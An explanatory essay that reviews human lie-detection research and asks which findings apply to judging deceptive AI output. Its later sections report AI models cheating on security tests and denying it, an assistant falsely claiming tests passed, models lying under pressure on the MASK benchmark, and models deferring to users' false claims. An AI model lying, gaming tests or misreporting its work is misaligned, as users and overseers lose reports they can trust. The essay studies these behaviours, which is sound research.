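# Which findings on human lie detection apply to judging deceptive AI output

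## What experiments found about people judging liars

Deception detection research, a field of psychology and communication studies, measures how well people distinguish lies from truthful statements. Its experiments go back at least to 1941. Hundreds of them share one basic design, in which a *sender* makes a statement and a *judge*, usually a stranger, decides whether it is truthful or deceptive.

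People now face a similar decision when they read the output of an AI model. A chatbot can report that it ran a test it never ran, or present a guess as an established fact, and its user has to decide whether to rely on the answer. *Deceptive output* is AI output that tends to create a false belief and that the model produced, or its training reinforced, because it has that effect. The model need not intend anything. Every sender in the lie detection experiments was human, so we can't assume that the results apply to AI output.

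### The standard experiment

An experimenter recruits senders, instructs them to lie or tell the truth, for instance about an opinion they hold or an event they have just witnessed, and usually films them. Judges who have never met the senders then watch the recordings and classify each statement as a lie or a truth, or rate its honesty on a scale. The judges have no polygraph, no training and no way to check the facts. Half of the statements are normally lies, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average.

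*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 206 documents that report experiments of this type. It covers 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 people each judged one 52-second statement from each of 16 senders. Most judges were college students, and about two thirds of the groups of judges could both see and hear the senders. About 40% of the groups judged senders who had a special incentive to be believed, but only 12% of the groups had a special incentive to judge well.

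Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had received training, already knew the senders, or could use systematic aids such as polygraph records. They also excluded studies that contained only lies or only truths. They therefore measured only how well strangers judge short statements on the spot.

### How accurate the judges were

On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly. They were right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies.

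These figures are unusually stable. Among the 292 groups that gave simple lie-or-truth answers, the worst averaged 31% correct and the best 73%, but fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%. Small studies produced most of the spread. After adjusting for variation from sampling different judges, Bond and DePaulo estimated the true standard deviation between studies at about 4.5 percentage points. Researchers occasionally report detection rates of about 70%. Bond and DePaulo consider chance the most plausible explanation, because those rates come from tests with few statements or from a subset of the judges.

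An accuracy of 54% is slightly better than guessing. Bond and DePaulo also expressed the result as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between how honest truths seemed and how honest lies seemed, divided by a standard deviation. It was about 0.4, larger than roughly 60% of the effects in a compilation of 474 lines of research in social psychology. The two results are compatible because the standard deviation mainly reflects how much judges differ from one another. They differ little, so even a small advantage over chance can produce a *d* of this size. The percentage is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a particular statement.

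### Separating skill from suspicion

A judge can catch more lies by getting better at telling lies from truths, or simply by calling more statements lies. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. In its model, each statement gives the judge some impression of dishonesty, and the judge answers "lie" when that impression passes a threshold. Lies produce somewhat stronger impressions than truths on average, but some truths seem more dishonest than some lies.

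*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. *Response bias* is a leaning towards one answer, which depends on where the judge sets the threshold. Both follow from two proportions: the hit rate H, which is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of truths that the judge calls lies. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With the average rates above:

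- H = 0.47, so z(H) = −0.075
- F = 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, so z(F) = −0.279
- d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.20
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = 0.18

A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell lies from truths at all. A judge who favors neither answer would need a d′ of 1 to get 69% right and a d′ of 2 to get 84% right, so 0.20 is very low. Bond and DePaulo report a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22. Their figures are slightly higher because they calculated d′ for each of 207 groups before averaging, and because the published 47% is actually 47.55%.

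The quantity c describes the judge's threshold for answering "lie". Zero would mean a neutral judge, and a positive value means that the judge needs more than a neutral impression of dishonesty to give that answer. This is the *truth bias*, the tendency to judge statements truthful more often than not, whether or not they are true. Researchers usually measure it more simply. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025), a paper on AI models as judges, uses the standard measure, which is the share of all statements that the judge calls truthful, with anything above 50% counting as a truth bias. Here the judges called 53% of the lies and 61% of the truths truthful, and since the test contained equal numbers of each, the share is 57%. Judges may not be the only cause. Bond and DePaulo point out that senders are trying to look honest and may partly succeed, and they leave open how much each side contributes.

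Suppose a warning makes a judge more suspicious, so that the judge catches 60% of lies instead of 47%. If the judge's sensitivity (d′) is still 0.20, the judge will also call 52% of truthful statements lies. The warning has shifted the judge's bias towards calling statements lies without improving the ability to tell lies from truths. Bond and DePaulo found the same trade-off across studies. Where judges caught more lies, they tended to recognise fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo attribute these differences largely to the judges' threshold for calling a statement a lie, rather than to skill.

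The truth bias explains little of the judges' low overall accuracy. With the same d′ of 0.24 but no bias, a judge would get 54.8% right, and the judges in these experiments got 54.5%.

The bias towards judging statements truthful matters much more outside the laboratory, where lies rarely make up half of what people hear. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the same judges would be right about 60% of the time if almost nobody lied and about 48% of the time if almost everybody did. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, judges with the average rates would flag 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 truths, so only about 12% of their accusations would be correct. A person who believed everything would judge 90% of the statements correctly. This calculation assumes that judges keep the same threshold when lies are rare, which they may not. Whether the bias is an error or a sensible policy therefore depends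 on how common deception is and how much harm a missed lie does.

In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from AI models. The people were right 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompt, and called 59% to 64% of statements truthful. These results broadly match the 2006 meta-analysis. Accuracy was a little lower and truth bias a little stronger, but differences this small are hard to tell from chance with so few judgments spread over several prompts. The AI models called between 67% and 99% of statements truthful, but that result doesn't show how people judge AI output.

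### Most cues are weak or useless

A *cue* is any observable feature of a sender or statement that a judge might use, such as hesitation, eye contact or the amount of detail. *Cue validity* is how strongly the cue is associated with deception. People can rely on a cue that has no validity: they believe all over the world that liars avoid eye contact, but lying is not associated with less eye contact.

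*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), the main source on cue validity, is a meta-analysis of 1,338 estimates of 158 cues. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming than truth-tellers and more tense. Their stories were less compelling and contained fewer ordinary imperfections and unusual contents. However, many behaviours had only a weak link to deception or no detectable link. Cues were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when the motive concerned their identity rather than money, and when the lie concealed a transgression.

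Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, picked out the 26 cues in that dataset that researchers had studied at least ten times. Only eight differed reliably between lies and truths. The table gives a selection, where *d* is the difference between lies and truths in standard deviations and a minus sign means that liars show less of the feature.

| Cue | Number of studies | *d* |
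|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 |
| Uncertainty in words and voice | 10 | +0.30 |
| Nervousness | 16 | +0.27 |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 |
| Delay before answering | 32 | +0.02 |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 |
| Filled pauses ("um", "er") | 16 | 0.00 |

Even the best of these cues helps a judge only a little. Someone who relied only on a cue with a *d* of 0.30, and who knew the ideal cut-off, would classify about 56% of statements correctly, assuming the cue follows a bell curve with equal spread in lies and truths. Levine notes that cues occur in clusters and that people respond to a sender's overall demeanour rather than to single cues, so adding up cues as if they were independent can mislead.

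The stronger effects in the literature have also tended to shrink. A 1981 meta-analysis put the difference in vocal pitch between liars and truth-tellers at 2.26 standard deviations. By 2003 the figure was 0.21, and a later, smaller meta-analysis put it at 0.18. The figure for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Hand movements did not follow this pattern, since the 2003 analysis found no difference across 29 studies, while one published four years later found a *d* of 0.38 from only five. Levine concludes that the effects get smaller as evidence accumulates. This is a reason to wait for a replication of any striking result about a single cue, in people or in machines.

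*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) tested whether people are poor at detecting lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because the cues to deception are weak.

### What changes the result, and by how much

Judges' accuracy depends modestly on how they receive a statement. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who saw silent video of the sender were right 50.5% of the time, barely above chance. Those who had only sound were right 53% of the time, and those with sound and picture 54%. In experiments that directly compared channels, judges also detected lies better when they could hear the sender than when they could only see the sender. They did better with written transcripts than with silent video, though only ten comparisons tested this, and about as well with transcripts as with sound. Most of people's small ability to detect lies thus seems to come from the words alone.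 In five comparisons, judges also trusted transcripts less than recordings with sound and picture.

People who badly want to be believed tend to look more deceptive. In studies that gave speakers no special incentive to be believed, judges called 57% of statements truthful, compared with 53% in studies that did. The gap was widest when judges saw only silent video (54% against 47%), and it disappeared when they heard only sound. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear disbelief come to resemble the popular image of a nervous liar, whether or not they are lying. The evidence comes from comparing different studies, which may differ in other ways too. Adjusting statistically for some of those differences narrows the overall gap to less than two percentage points.

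The effect of senders' incentives on judges' accuracy is less clear. In studies that varied the incentive, judges distinguished lies from truths slightly better when the sender was motivated. Comparisons between studies show no such advantage.

Preparation, familiarity and conversation have effects of similar size. Judges did slightly worse when senders had time to plan what they would say. Some earlier exposure to the same sender raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%. Across studies, people talking with the sender judged 65% of statements truthful, compared with 56% for onlookers. In controlled experiments, though, they were no worse than onlookers at distinguishing lies from truths. None of these conditions brings accuracy close to the level needed for an important decision.

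### Judges differ little, senders differ more

Bond and DePaulo found no difference in accuracy between lay people and experts, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists, auditors and others whose work exposes them to lies, in 19 studies where both groups judged the same statements (*d* = −0.025, marginally in favour of the lay people). Across all studies, experts were about one percentage point more accurate, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for other features of the studies. That wider comparison did suggest that experts are more sceptical. They called 52% of statements truthful, while lay people called 56% truthful. As the signal detection analysis implies, greater scepticism without greater sensitivity catches more lies only by misjudging more true statements.

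In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008 and covering 247 samples, Bond and DePaulo found that senders differ in believability far more than judges differ in skill. The verdict on a statement therefore depends more on who makes it than on who evaluates it. An organisation that wanted better verdicts would gain little by searching for gifted lie detectors, and might gain more by asking what makes a given sender easy to believe.

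### Truth-default theory

Levine calls most explanations of lie detection cue theories. According to these theories, lying puts a person in a different psychological state from telling the truth, and an attentive judge can see or hear signs of that state. The liar may feel fear or guilt, or may need more mental effort to keep a story straight. Levine rejects this explanation and proposes *truth-default theory*, in which people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. In this theory, liars and truth-tellers communicate from the same motives, so demeanour reveals little about whether someone is lying. People instead detect lies by attending to a statement's content and context, and by persuading the sender to be honest.

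The standard experiment cannot fully test one of the theory's claims, because asking "lie or truth?" raises the possibility of a lie, whereas in daily life the question may never arise. For this reason Bond and DePaulo suspect that their figure of about 56% truth judgments understates how readily people believe one another. They also cite a study in which people described how they had discovered real lies. The participants seldom mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had learned the truth days, weeks or months later from physical evidence or a third party, neither of which is available to judges in the standard experiment.

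### How AI models come to write what they write

The training of an AI model has no close parallel in these experiments. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people then compare the model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of what people rate highly. This procedure rewards approval, which often but not always coincides with truth.

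A *reasoning model* generates working text, made up of *reasoning tokens*, before it gives its answer. Developers train the model to use these tokens largely on problems with answers that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Many products hide the working text or show only a summary, so the person judging the answer often sees little else.

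## Working out what each finding depends on

A finding on human lie detection applies to AI output only if whatever produced the finding is still present when the sender is an AI model. The first step is therefore to identify what the finding depends on, which may be the liar's inner state, the judge's habits, the setting, or the relation between liar and judge. Many findings depend on more than one of these.

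### Four things a finding can depend on

Some findings depend on the liar's internal state. People's voices rise slightly when they lie, and the usual explanation is tension. People who badly want to be believed look more deceptive, probably because they fear disbelief. The human experiments don't support applying such findings to AI unless someone shows that the model has a state with the same effect. AI output might still show the same pattern for another reason, but the human experiments would not be evidence for it.

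Findings about the judge's habits are different, because the judge is still a person. The truth bias is the clearest example. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims, describes the presumption of truth as sensible, since most people tell the truth most of the time. People formed this habit among other people, but it may well persist when they read AI output, whether or not it is sensible there.

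How accurately people detect lies depends on the setting. According to *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection*, the familiar average of 54% accuracy applies to the standard experiment, in which judges can't use evidence, content or motive. More than two dozen experiments since 2006 have reported much better results with other approaches. The 54% average doesn't apply to a detective who has fingerprints, or to a user who can open the file that a chatbot claims to have edited.

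Finally, a finding may depend on the relationship between the sender and the judge. Judges do slightly better with senders they have seen before, and people in a conversation trust each other more than onlookers trust them. A judge's ideas about lying must also fit the particular sender.

Only the findings that depend on the liar's inner state do not apply simply because the sender is a machine. Whether the others apply depends on facts about the judge, the task and the model, and those facts must be checked.

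It isn't always obvious what a finding depends on. *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) examined 144 groups of senders, including 16 groups of highly motivated liars, most of whom were covering up a crime. Cues predicted deception about equally well whether or not the liars were highly motivated, and whether or not strong emotion was involved. One explanation is that pressure affects truth-tellers too. Many researchers have assumed that lies show because strong feelings escape the liar's control, which they call *leakage*. If so, lies should be easier to detect when the stakes are high, so the result counts against leakage as the main source of evidence. It leaves open other inner causes, such as mental effort or the lack of a real memory to draw on.

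### The lens model

The *lens model*, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in 1952, separates the quality of the evidence from the judge's use of it. A judge cannot observe deception directly and infers it from uncertain cues, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. The judge can go wrong because the cues reveal little or because the judge uses them badly.

To apply the model, researchers record several cues for each of many statements, along with whether the statement was deceptive and how the judge rated it. They then fit two equations to the same cues. One predicts deception and the other predicts the judge's verdicts. This gives four quantities:

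- *r*, the judge's accuracy, is the correlation between actual deception and the judge's verdicts.
- *Re* is the correlation between actual deception and the best prediction of it from the cues. It measures how informative the cues are (the *e* stands for environment).
- *Rs* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the best prediction of those verdicts from the cues. It is low if the judge is inconsistent or relies on something that the researchers did not record (the *s* stands for subject).
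- *G* is the correlation between the two predictions. It measures how well the judge's weighting of the cues matches the weighting that would reveal deception.

The full lens model equation is:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

C is the correlation between the parts of deception and judgment that the two equations fail to predict. Suppose that a judge spots a false date, but the researchers recorded only hesitation and amount of detail. The date helps the judge without appearing in either prediction, so its contribution goes into C. If C is zero, the last term (the residual term) disappears and the equation becomes:

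r = G × Re × Rs

Because the three factors multiply, one low value is enough to keep accuracy low. G can also be negative, in which case the judge does worse than chance. In their 2020 experiments, Stel and colleagues made some participants distrustful and showed them a misleading cue. Those participants' accuracy was below chance, and in a *Response* to a commentary on the experiments, the researchers suggest that the cue was partly responsible.

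The equation leaves out response bias. A judge who becomes more suspicious of every statement to the same degree keeps the same r, so the truth bias has to be analyzed separately.

For AI output, the model is useful mainly because it shows what can change when the judge does not. Re depends on the statements and the setting, Rs depends largely on the judge, and G depends on both. If a judge applies exactly the same rules to a new kind of sender, G can fall from high to low because the cues that reveal deception have changed.

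### Why people catch so few lies

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond used four meta-analyses to test whether wrong cues or weak cues explain people's poor accuracy.

The first analysis covered 128 documents, with 4,638 senders and 18,837 judges, and measured how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with being judged deceptive. People tended to judge senders deceptive when they seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), and truthful when their statements were plausible. Eye contact correlated only weakly with being judged deceptive (−0.15), although people in surveys name gaze aversion more often than any other sign of lying. The cues people say they use are therefore a poor guide to the ones that influence their judgments.

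The second meta-analysis compared these results with the link between each cue and actual deception, using 57 cues that appeared in both sets of research. Cues that were better signs of lying also tended to influence judges more (a correlation of 0.59 across cues). Judges mostly got the direction right but gave the cues too much weight. The average cue correlated at about 0.25 with their verdicts and only 0.09 with deception. Once Hartwig and Bond allowed for this general overweighting, only arm movements still differed significantly between the two sets.

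Because the two sets came from different studies, Hartwig and Bond repeated the comparison within 25 groups of senders for whom the same study had measured both, and found a closer match, at 0.72.

The fourth meta-analysis supplied the numbers for the lens model. Across 59 groups of senders, combinations of cues predicted deception with an Re of 0.36. Across 30 groups, they predicted judges' verdicts with an Rs of 0.63. Hartwig and Bond took the accuracy correlation of 0.21 from Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis and worked backwards to G:

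G = 0.21 ÷ (0.36 × 0.63) = 0.93

They compared their results with those of *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis of about five decades of lens model research on other kinds of judgment.

| Quantity | Judging deception | Other judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (r) | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Information in the cues (Re) | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Predictability of the judge (Rs) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
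| Match between the two (G) | 0.93 | 0.80 |

By these figures, judges of deception weigh cues better than people do in other tasks, but their cues are much less informative. Weighing the cues perfectly (G = 1) would raise their accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. Cues as informative as those in other tasks (Re = 0.80) would raise it to 0.47. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people fail mainly because valid cues are scarce. They recommend questioning people in ways that make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, rather than teaching judges which cues to watch.

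### How firm is this explanation?

The value of 0.93 is less certain than it looks. Hartwig and Bond inferred G from averages across different sets of studies, because the individual studies did not report it. They also assumed that C was zero. With the small values of C typical in other fields, they calculated that G would be between 0.73 and 0.86.

The accuracy figure raises a further problem, because the three inputs don't measure quite the same thing. If half of the statements are lies, and a judge labels half of the statements as lies, the share of correct answers is (1 + r) ÷ 2. An r of 0.21 would mean about 60% correct, yet people average 54%, which corresponds to an r of about 0.08. The two values differ because Bond and DePaulo derived the 0.21 from their standardised difference, *d*, rather than from the percentage correct. Putting 0.08 into the equation and leaving the rest alone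 would cut G to about 0.35. That would be unfair too, because the Rs of 0.63 describes how deceptive senders appeared to groups of judges, and a group's average is easier to predict than one person's verdict. The direct comparisons of cues in the second and third meta-analyses avoid this problem, and they are better evidence that people's intuitions are broadly right.

Estimates of how well the cues predict deception have also changed. Hartwig and Bond (2014) found that combinations of cues predicted deception with an Re of 0.52. They estimated that this would fall to 0.42 if researchers applied the same equations to new statements, which is enough to classify about 68% of them correctly. With an Re of 0.42 instead of 0.36, the inferred G falls from 0.93 to 0.79. People may therefore be missing some usable evidence, although their task is harder because researchers fit the equations to statements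 they already know to be true or false.

The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere and colleagues, 2023). In nine studies, people judged handwritten statements, transcripts, videotaped interviews or live interviews. They performed at chance when they used any cues they liked, but consistently told lies from truths when they had to rely only on how detailed the statement was. *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* gives figures for two of the studies. In one, judges who used detail alone were right 59% of the time, against 54% for judges who considered four cues. In the other, where the judges using detail alone also had an explicit decision rule, the figures were 66% and 59%.

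Some of the failure must come from the judges, because nothing about the statements explains these gains. But the gains don't show that people normally choose the wrong cues, since following a single rule also makes someone judge more consistently, which would raise Rs even if G stayed the same.

The advice doesn't always work either. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, observers told to look for detail recognised the deceptive interviewee only 23% of the time, compared with 43% without the instructions. They also found the interviewee more believable. Knowing the right cues seems to help little anyway. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, asked 246 people what they thought gave liars away. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated truthful statements as slightly more credible but were no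 better at rating lies.

Part of the disagreement may come from the material studied. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* notes that the standard dataset on cues consists almost entirely of studies from 1970 to 1997, when researchers concentrated on nonverbal behaviour and on lies about emotions. What people say about events may be more revealing. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a difference in total detail of 0.55 standard deviations between truth-tellers and liars, nearly twice the 2003 estimate. However, *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* describes an analysis by Luke, who found flexible coding and selective reporting in research on cues, problems that tend to make weak cues look stronger than they are.

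On balance, people fail in the standard experiment mostly because evidence is scarce. When they judge detailed accounts of events, poor use of the evidence probably explains more of their failure. Either could be the main cause of failure in judging AI output, and a low score would not show which.

### Two judges with the same score

Imagine two people who each check a large set of AI answers, half of them deceptive. Judge A sees short answers with almost nothing in them to separate the deceptive from the truthful, but makes good use of what there is. Judge B sees long reports in which the deceptive ones often contradict themselves, but mostly goes by how professional the writing sounds. Both are equally consistent, and the residual term is zero. With invented values, their accuracy is:

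- Judge A: r = 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108
- Judge B: r = 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.108

If each judge calls half the answers deceptive, each is right about 55% of the time. A researcher who looked only at their scores might conclude that AI deception is as hard to detect as human lying, and for the same reason.

Even with perfect weighting and consistency, Judge A could not exceed an r of 0.2, or 60% correct. Training would do little for Judge A, who needs better evidence, such as the source documents or a record of what the model actually did. Judge B already has evidence that could support up to 80% correct, so a checklist or instructions to look for contradictions might help a great deal.

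An accuracy of 55% on AI output would resemble the result for human lies, but it wouldn't confirm that the same explanation applies. To test that, a researcher has to measure how informative the cues are as well as how often the judges are right.

### Predictions for AI senders

The table applies the first step to the main findings about human senders. The predictions are based on what each finding depends on and do not yet use evidence about AI models. "No prediction" means that the human result gives no good reason to expect either the same pattern or its opposite.

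| Finding about human senders | What it mainly depends on | Prediction for an AI sender |
|---|---|---|
| Judges are right only slightly more often than chance | Setting, and how informative the cues are | No prediction; accuracy could be higher or lower |
| Judges call most statements truthful | Judge's habits | Holds at first, but may weaken if the judge expects errors from AI |
| More suspicion catches more lies but causes more false alarms | Judge's threshold | Holds whenever sensitivity stays the same |
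| Liars seem more tense and speak at a slightly higher pitch | Liar's inner state and body | Fails |
| Liars sound less certain | Liar's inner state | Fails as an inference from human lying; any link needs new evidence |
| Liars give fewer details | Liar's memory, effort and caution | Fails as an inference from human lying; any link needs new evidence |
| Senders who want to be believed look more deceptive | Liar's inner state, mainly as it shows on video | Fails |
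| Planned lies are slightly harder to detect | Liar's mental effort | Fails as an inference from human lying |
| Judges do worse with silent video than with words | Setting | Results for transcripts are the closest comparison for text; results for video do not apply |
| Earlier exposure to the sender helps a little | Relation between liar and judge | Holds only if the model behaves consistently from one occasion to the next |
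| People trust a conversation partner more than onlookers do | Relation between liar and judge | Uncertain; depends on whether users treat the model as a partner |
| Judges differ little in skill, and experts do no better | How informative the cues are, and lack of relevant knowledge | May fail where subject knowledge exposes false claims |
| Senders differ more in believability than judges do in skill | Differences in senders' manner | No prediction; models may differ less or more than people do |
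| People usually discover lies later, from evidence or third parties | Setting | Holds where independent evidence exists |

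## Deciding what counts as a deceptive output when intent is uncertain

In human lie detection experiments, researchers know which statements are lies because they told participants, who knew the truth, when to lie. When an AI model misleads someone in ordinary use, usually nobody has told it to. The user may find out that a statement is false, but that doesn't show whether the model had the correct information.

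Asking the model is unreliable because a denial is weak evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Researchers can copy the design of human lie detection studies by instructing a model to lie, but the results may not apply to models that mislead people without being told to. They can also train a model to deceive and then study it as a *model organism*, but training it to make false statements may also change what it treats as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that many existing model organisms do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, so earlier tests of AI lie detectors are hard to interpret.

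Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms whose reasoning tokens revealed their hidden beliefs, and tested four detectors on them. Three detectors used the model's internal activity or the probabilities it gave to words, and all three did much worse on these models than on models that had simply been told to lie. The fourth read the reasoning tokens and reached 82% accuracy, averaged over lies and truths. That figure is partly an artefact of the researchers' checks, which favoured models whose beliefs were readable in those tokens. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

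### One false sentence, four explanations

Suppose a coding assistant reports "All 40 tests passed" when three tests failed. The report is false regardless of why the assistant made it, but there are at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | How the sentence came about | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The report contradicts what the model otherwise gives as true | In reply to a neutral question, the model consistently answers that three tests failed |
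| Honest error | The model misread the test log | The model gives the same wrong answer to a neutral question, and a clearer log corrects it |
| Indifference to truth ("bullshit") | The model wrote what such reports usually contain | The claim stays the same when someone changes the results in the log |
| Functional deception | Training rewarded claims of success because people believed them | Such claims became more common in training when the people rating them could not check the results |

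The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech that shows no concern for the truth, unlike lying, which requires the speaker to keep track of the truth to hide it. Hicks and colleagues applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024. Zhan, Xu and colleagues take the same view in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024), on the grounds that language models lack self-awareness and knowledge about the world. Even a correct answer can be bullshit in this sense, since it would be correct only by luck or because the training text happened to be right.

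These explanations can overlap. Lying, error and indifference concern the model's state when it wrote the sentence, while functional deception concerns why it tends to write such sentences. For example, an assistant might correctly say that a task failed when asked a neutral question, but still claim success in its reports because people had rewarded that claim. Its report would then be both a lie and functional deception.

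An output can be functionally deceptive without intent, but a misleading effect alone is not enough. If a model quotes an outdated price, it misleads the customer, but this is an honest error unless training favoured the output because it was misleading.

### Does deception require intent?

Many researchers and developers define lying in terms of belief and intent. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie if it differs from the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) similarly defines lying as knowingly making false statements "intended to be received as true".

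The best argument for calling an output deceptive only when the model believes it is false is that lies and errors respond to different remedies. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were not more honest (−0.60). A test that counted every falsehood as deception would make larger models look more honest when they were only better informed. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *The MASK Benchmark*, the team is confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

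Requiring intent also keeps the word "deception" from covering everything that misleads people. A stopped clock creates false beliefs, but it would be odd to call it deceptive.

Others, such as Park and colleagues in their 2024 survey of AI deception, define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. The best argument for this view is that training can favour misleading outputs whether or not the model has anything like an intention. Similarly, some harmless flies have the stripes of a wasp, which spread because they fooled predators, though the flies intend nothing. The same reasoning answers the objection about the clock, since misleading people isn't what makes a clock stop. Requiring proof of intent would also let developers dismiss a persistent pattern of misleading output on the grounds that nobody can observe what a model intends.

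Zhan and colleagues go further in separating deception from the machine's state. They argue that language models cannot themselves deceive because they cannot represent another person's mind. People can still form false beliefs through their own mental shortcuts and the way a product presents its answers. They call this *banal deception*, a term from the media scholar Simone Natale, and place much of the responsibility on designers.

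Under either definition, a judge can't identify deception from a single answer alone. Showing that an answer is a lie takes evidence of what the model reports elsewhere, and showing functional deception takes evidence about its training or its behaviour across many cases. How much the judge needs to know depends on the decision. A user deciding whether to rely on a test report only needs to know whether it is false. An investigator trying to prevent the next false report also needs to know why the model wrote it, since clearer logs may prevent errors but won't stop a model from lying.

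### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK, which stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, is the best-known attempt to supply the missing label. Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 test cases, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a fact that someone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test then has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, which creates a reason to make a false statement. It might ask for a press statement that needs a convenient statistic, or for the next part of a draft that already contains a falsehood.
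2. They ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no facts they also ask two related questions. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief.
3. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims.

MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and measures accuracy separately by comparing that belief with the facts. A model that consistently gives the poverty rate as 4%, even under pressure, is therefore inaccurate but honest. One that gives the correct figure of 11.4% when asked neutrally but 4% under pressure is accurate but dishonest. Even a true statement would count as a lie if the model believed the false figure and gave the true one under pressure.

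The automatic MASK labels are imperfect, matching Ren and colleagues' hand labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. The researchers also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been truthful, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies matched the MASK labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. This supports the labels for GPT-4o, but the UK cheating tests give reason not to expect such truthful replies elsewhere.

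Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into MASK's scenarios and did not check for it in each answer. MASK also doesn't settle the argument about bullshit, because a model could answer consistently without any concern for the truth. If a model's answers are inconsistent, MASK records the model as having no belief, so the output cannot count as a lie.

A change of answer under pressure is also ambiguous, because the pressure may have changed the model's belief. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that presented new evidence. WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026) describes a test in which this ambiguity is harder to rule out. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology had five models produce true and false claims and then verify them. A user then insisted that the false claims were true. Some models went along with claims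 they had identified as false. They may have been trying to please the user, as the lead researcher suggests, but they may also have treated the user's insistence as evidence.

### The latest MASK results

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in 2025. Among ten prominent ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63%. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, and many of the remaining answers were evasive.

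Scale Labs' public *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 private cases and shows honesty scores from about 42 to 96 out of 100. The score is the percentage of answers that are not lies, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief, which together make up roughly 25% to 35% of answers. A model that scored 60, with 30% of its answers in these two groups, was explicitly honest in only 30% of its answers.

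Newer models often score well on honesty, but progress has not been steady. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports a lower honesty rate for it than for any other Claude model since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 more often wrote false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) called for them. In its reasoning tokens, the model identified the moon landing claim as false but treated the request as "low-harm".

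In a separate automated audit, Anthropic found that the same model was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. A lower MASK score therefore doesn't mean users will see more false reports of finished work. MASK measures whether a model contradicts itself under a particular kind of pressure.

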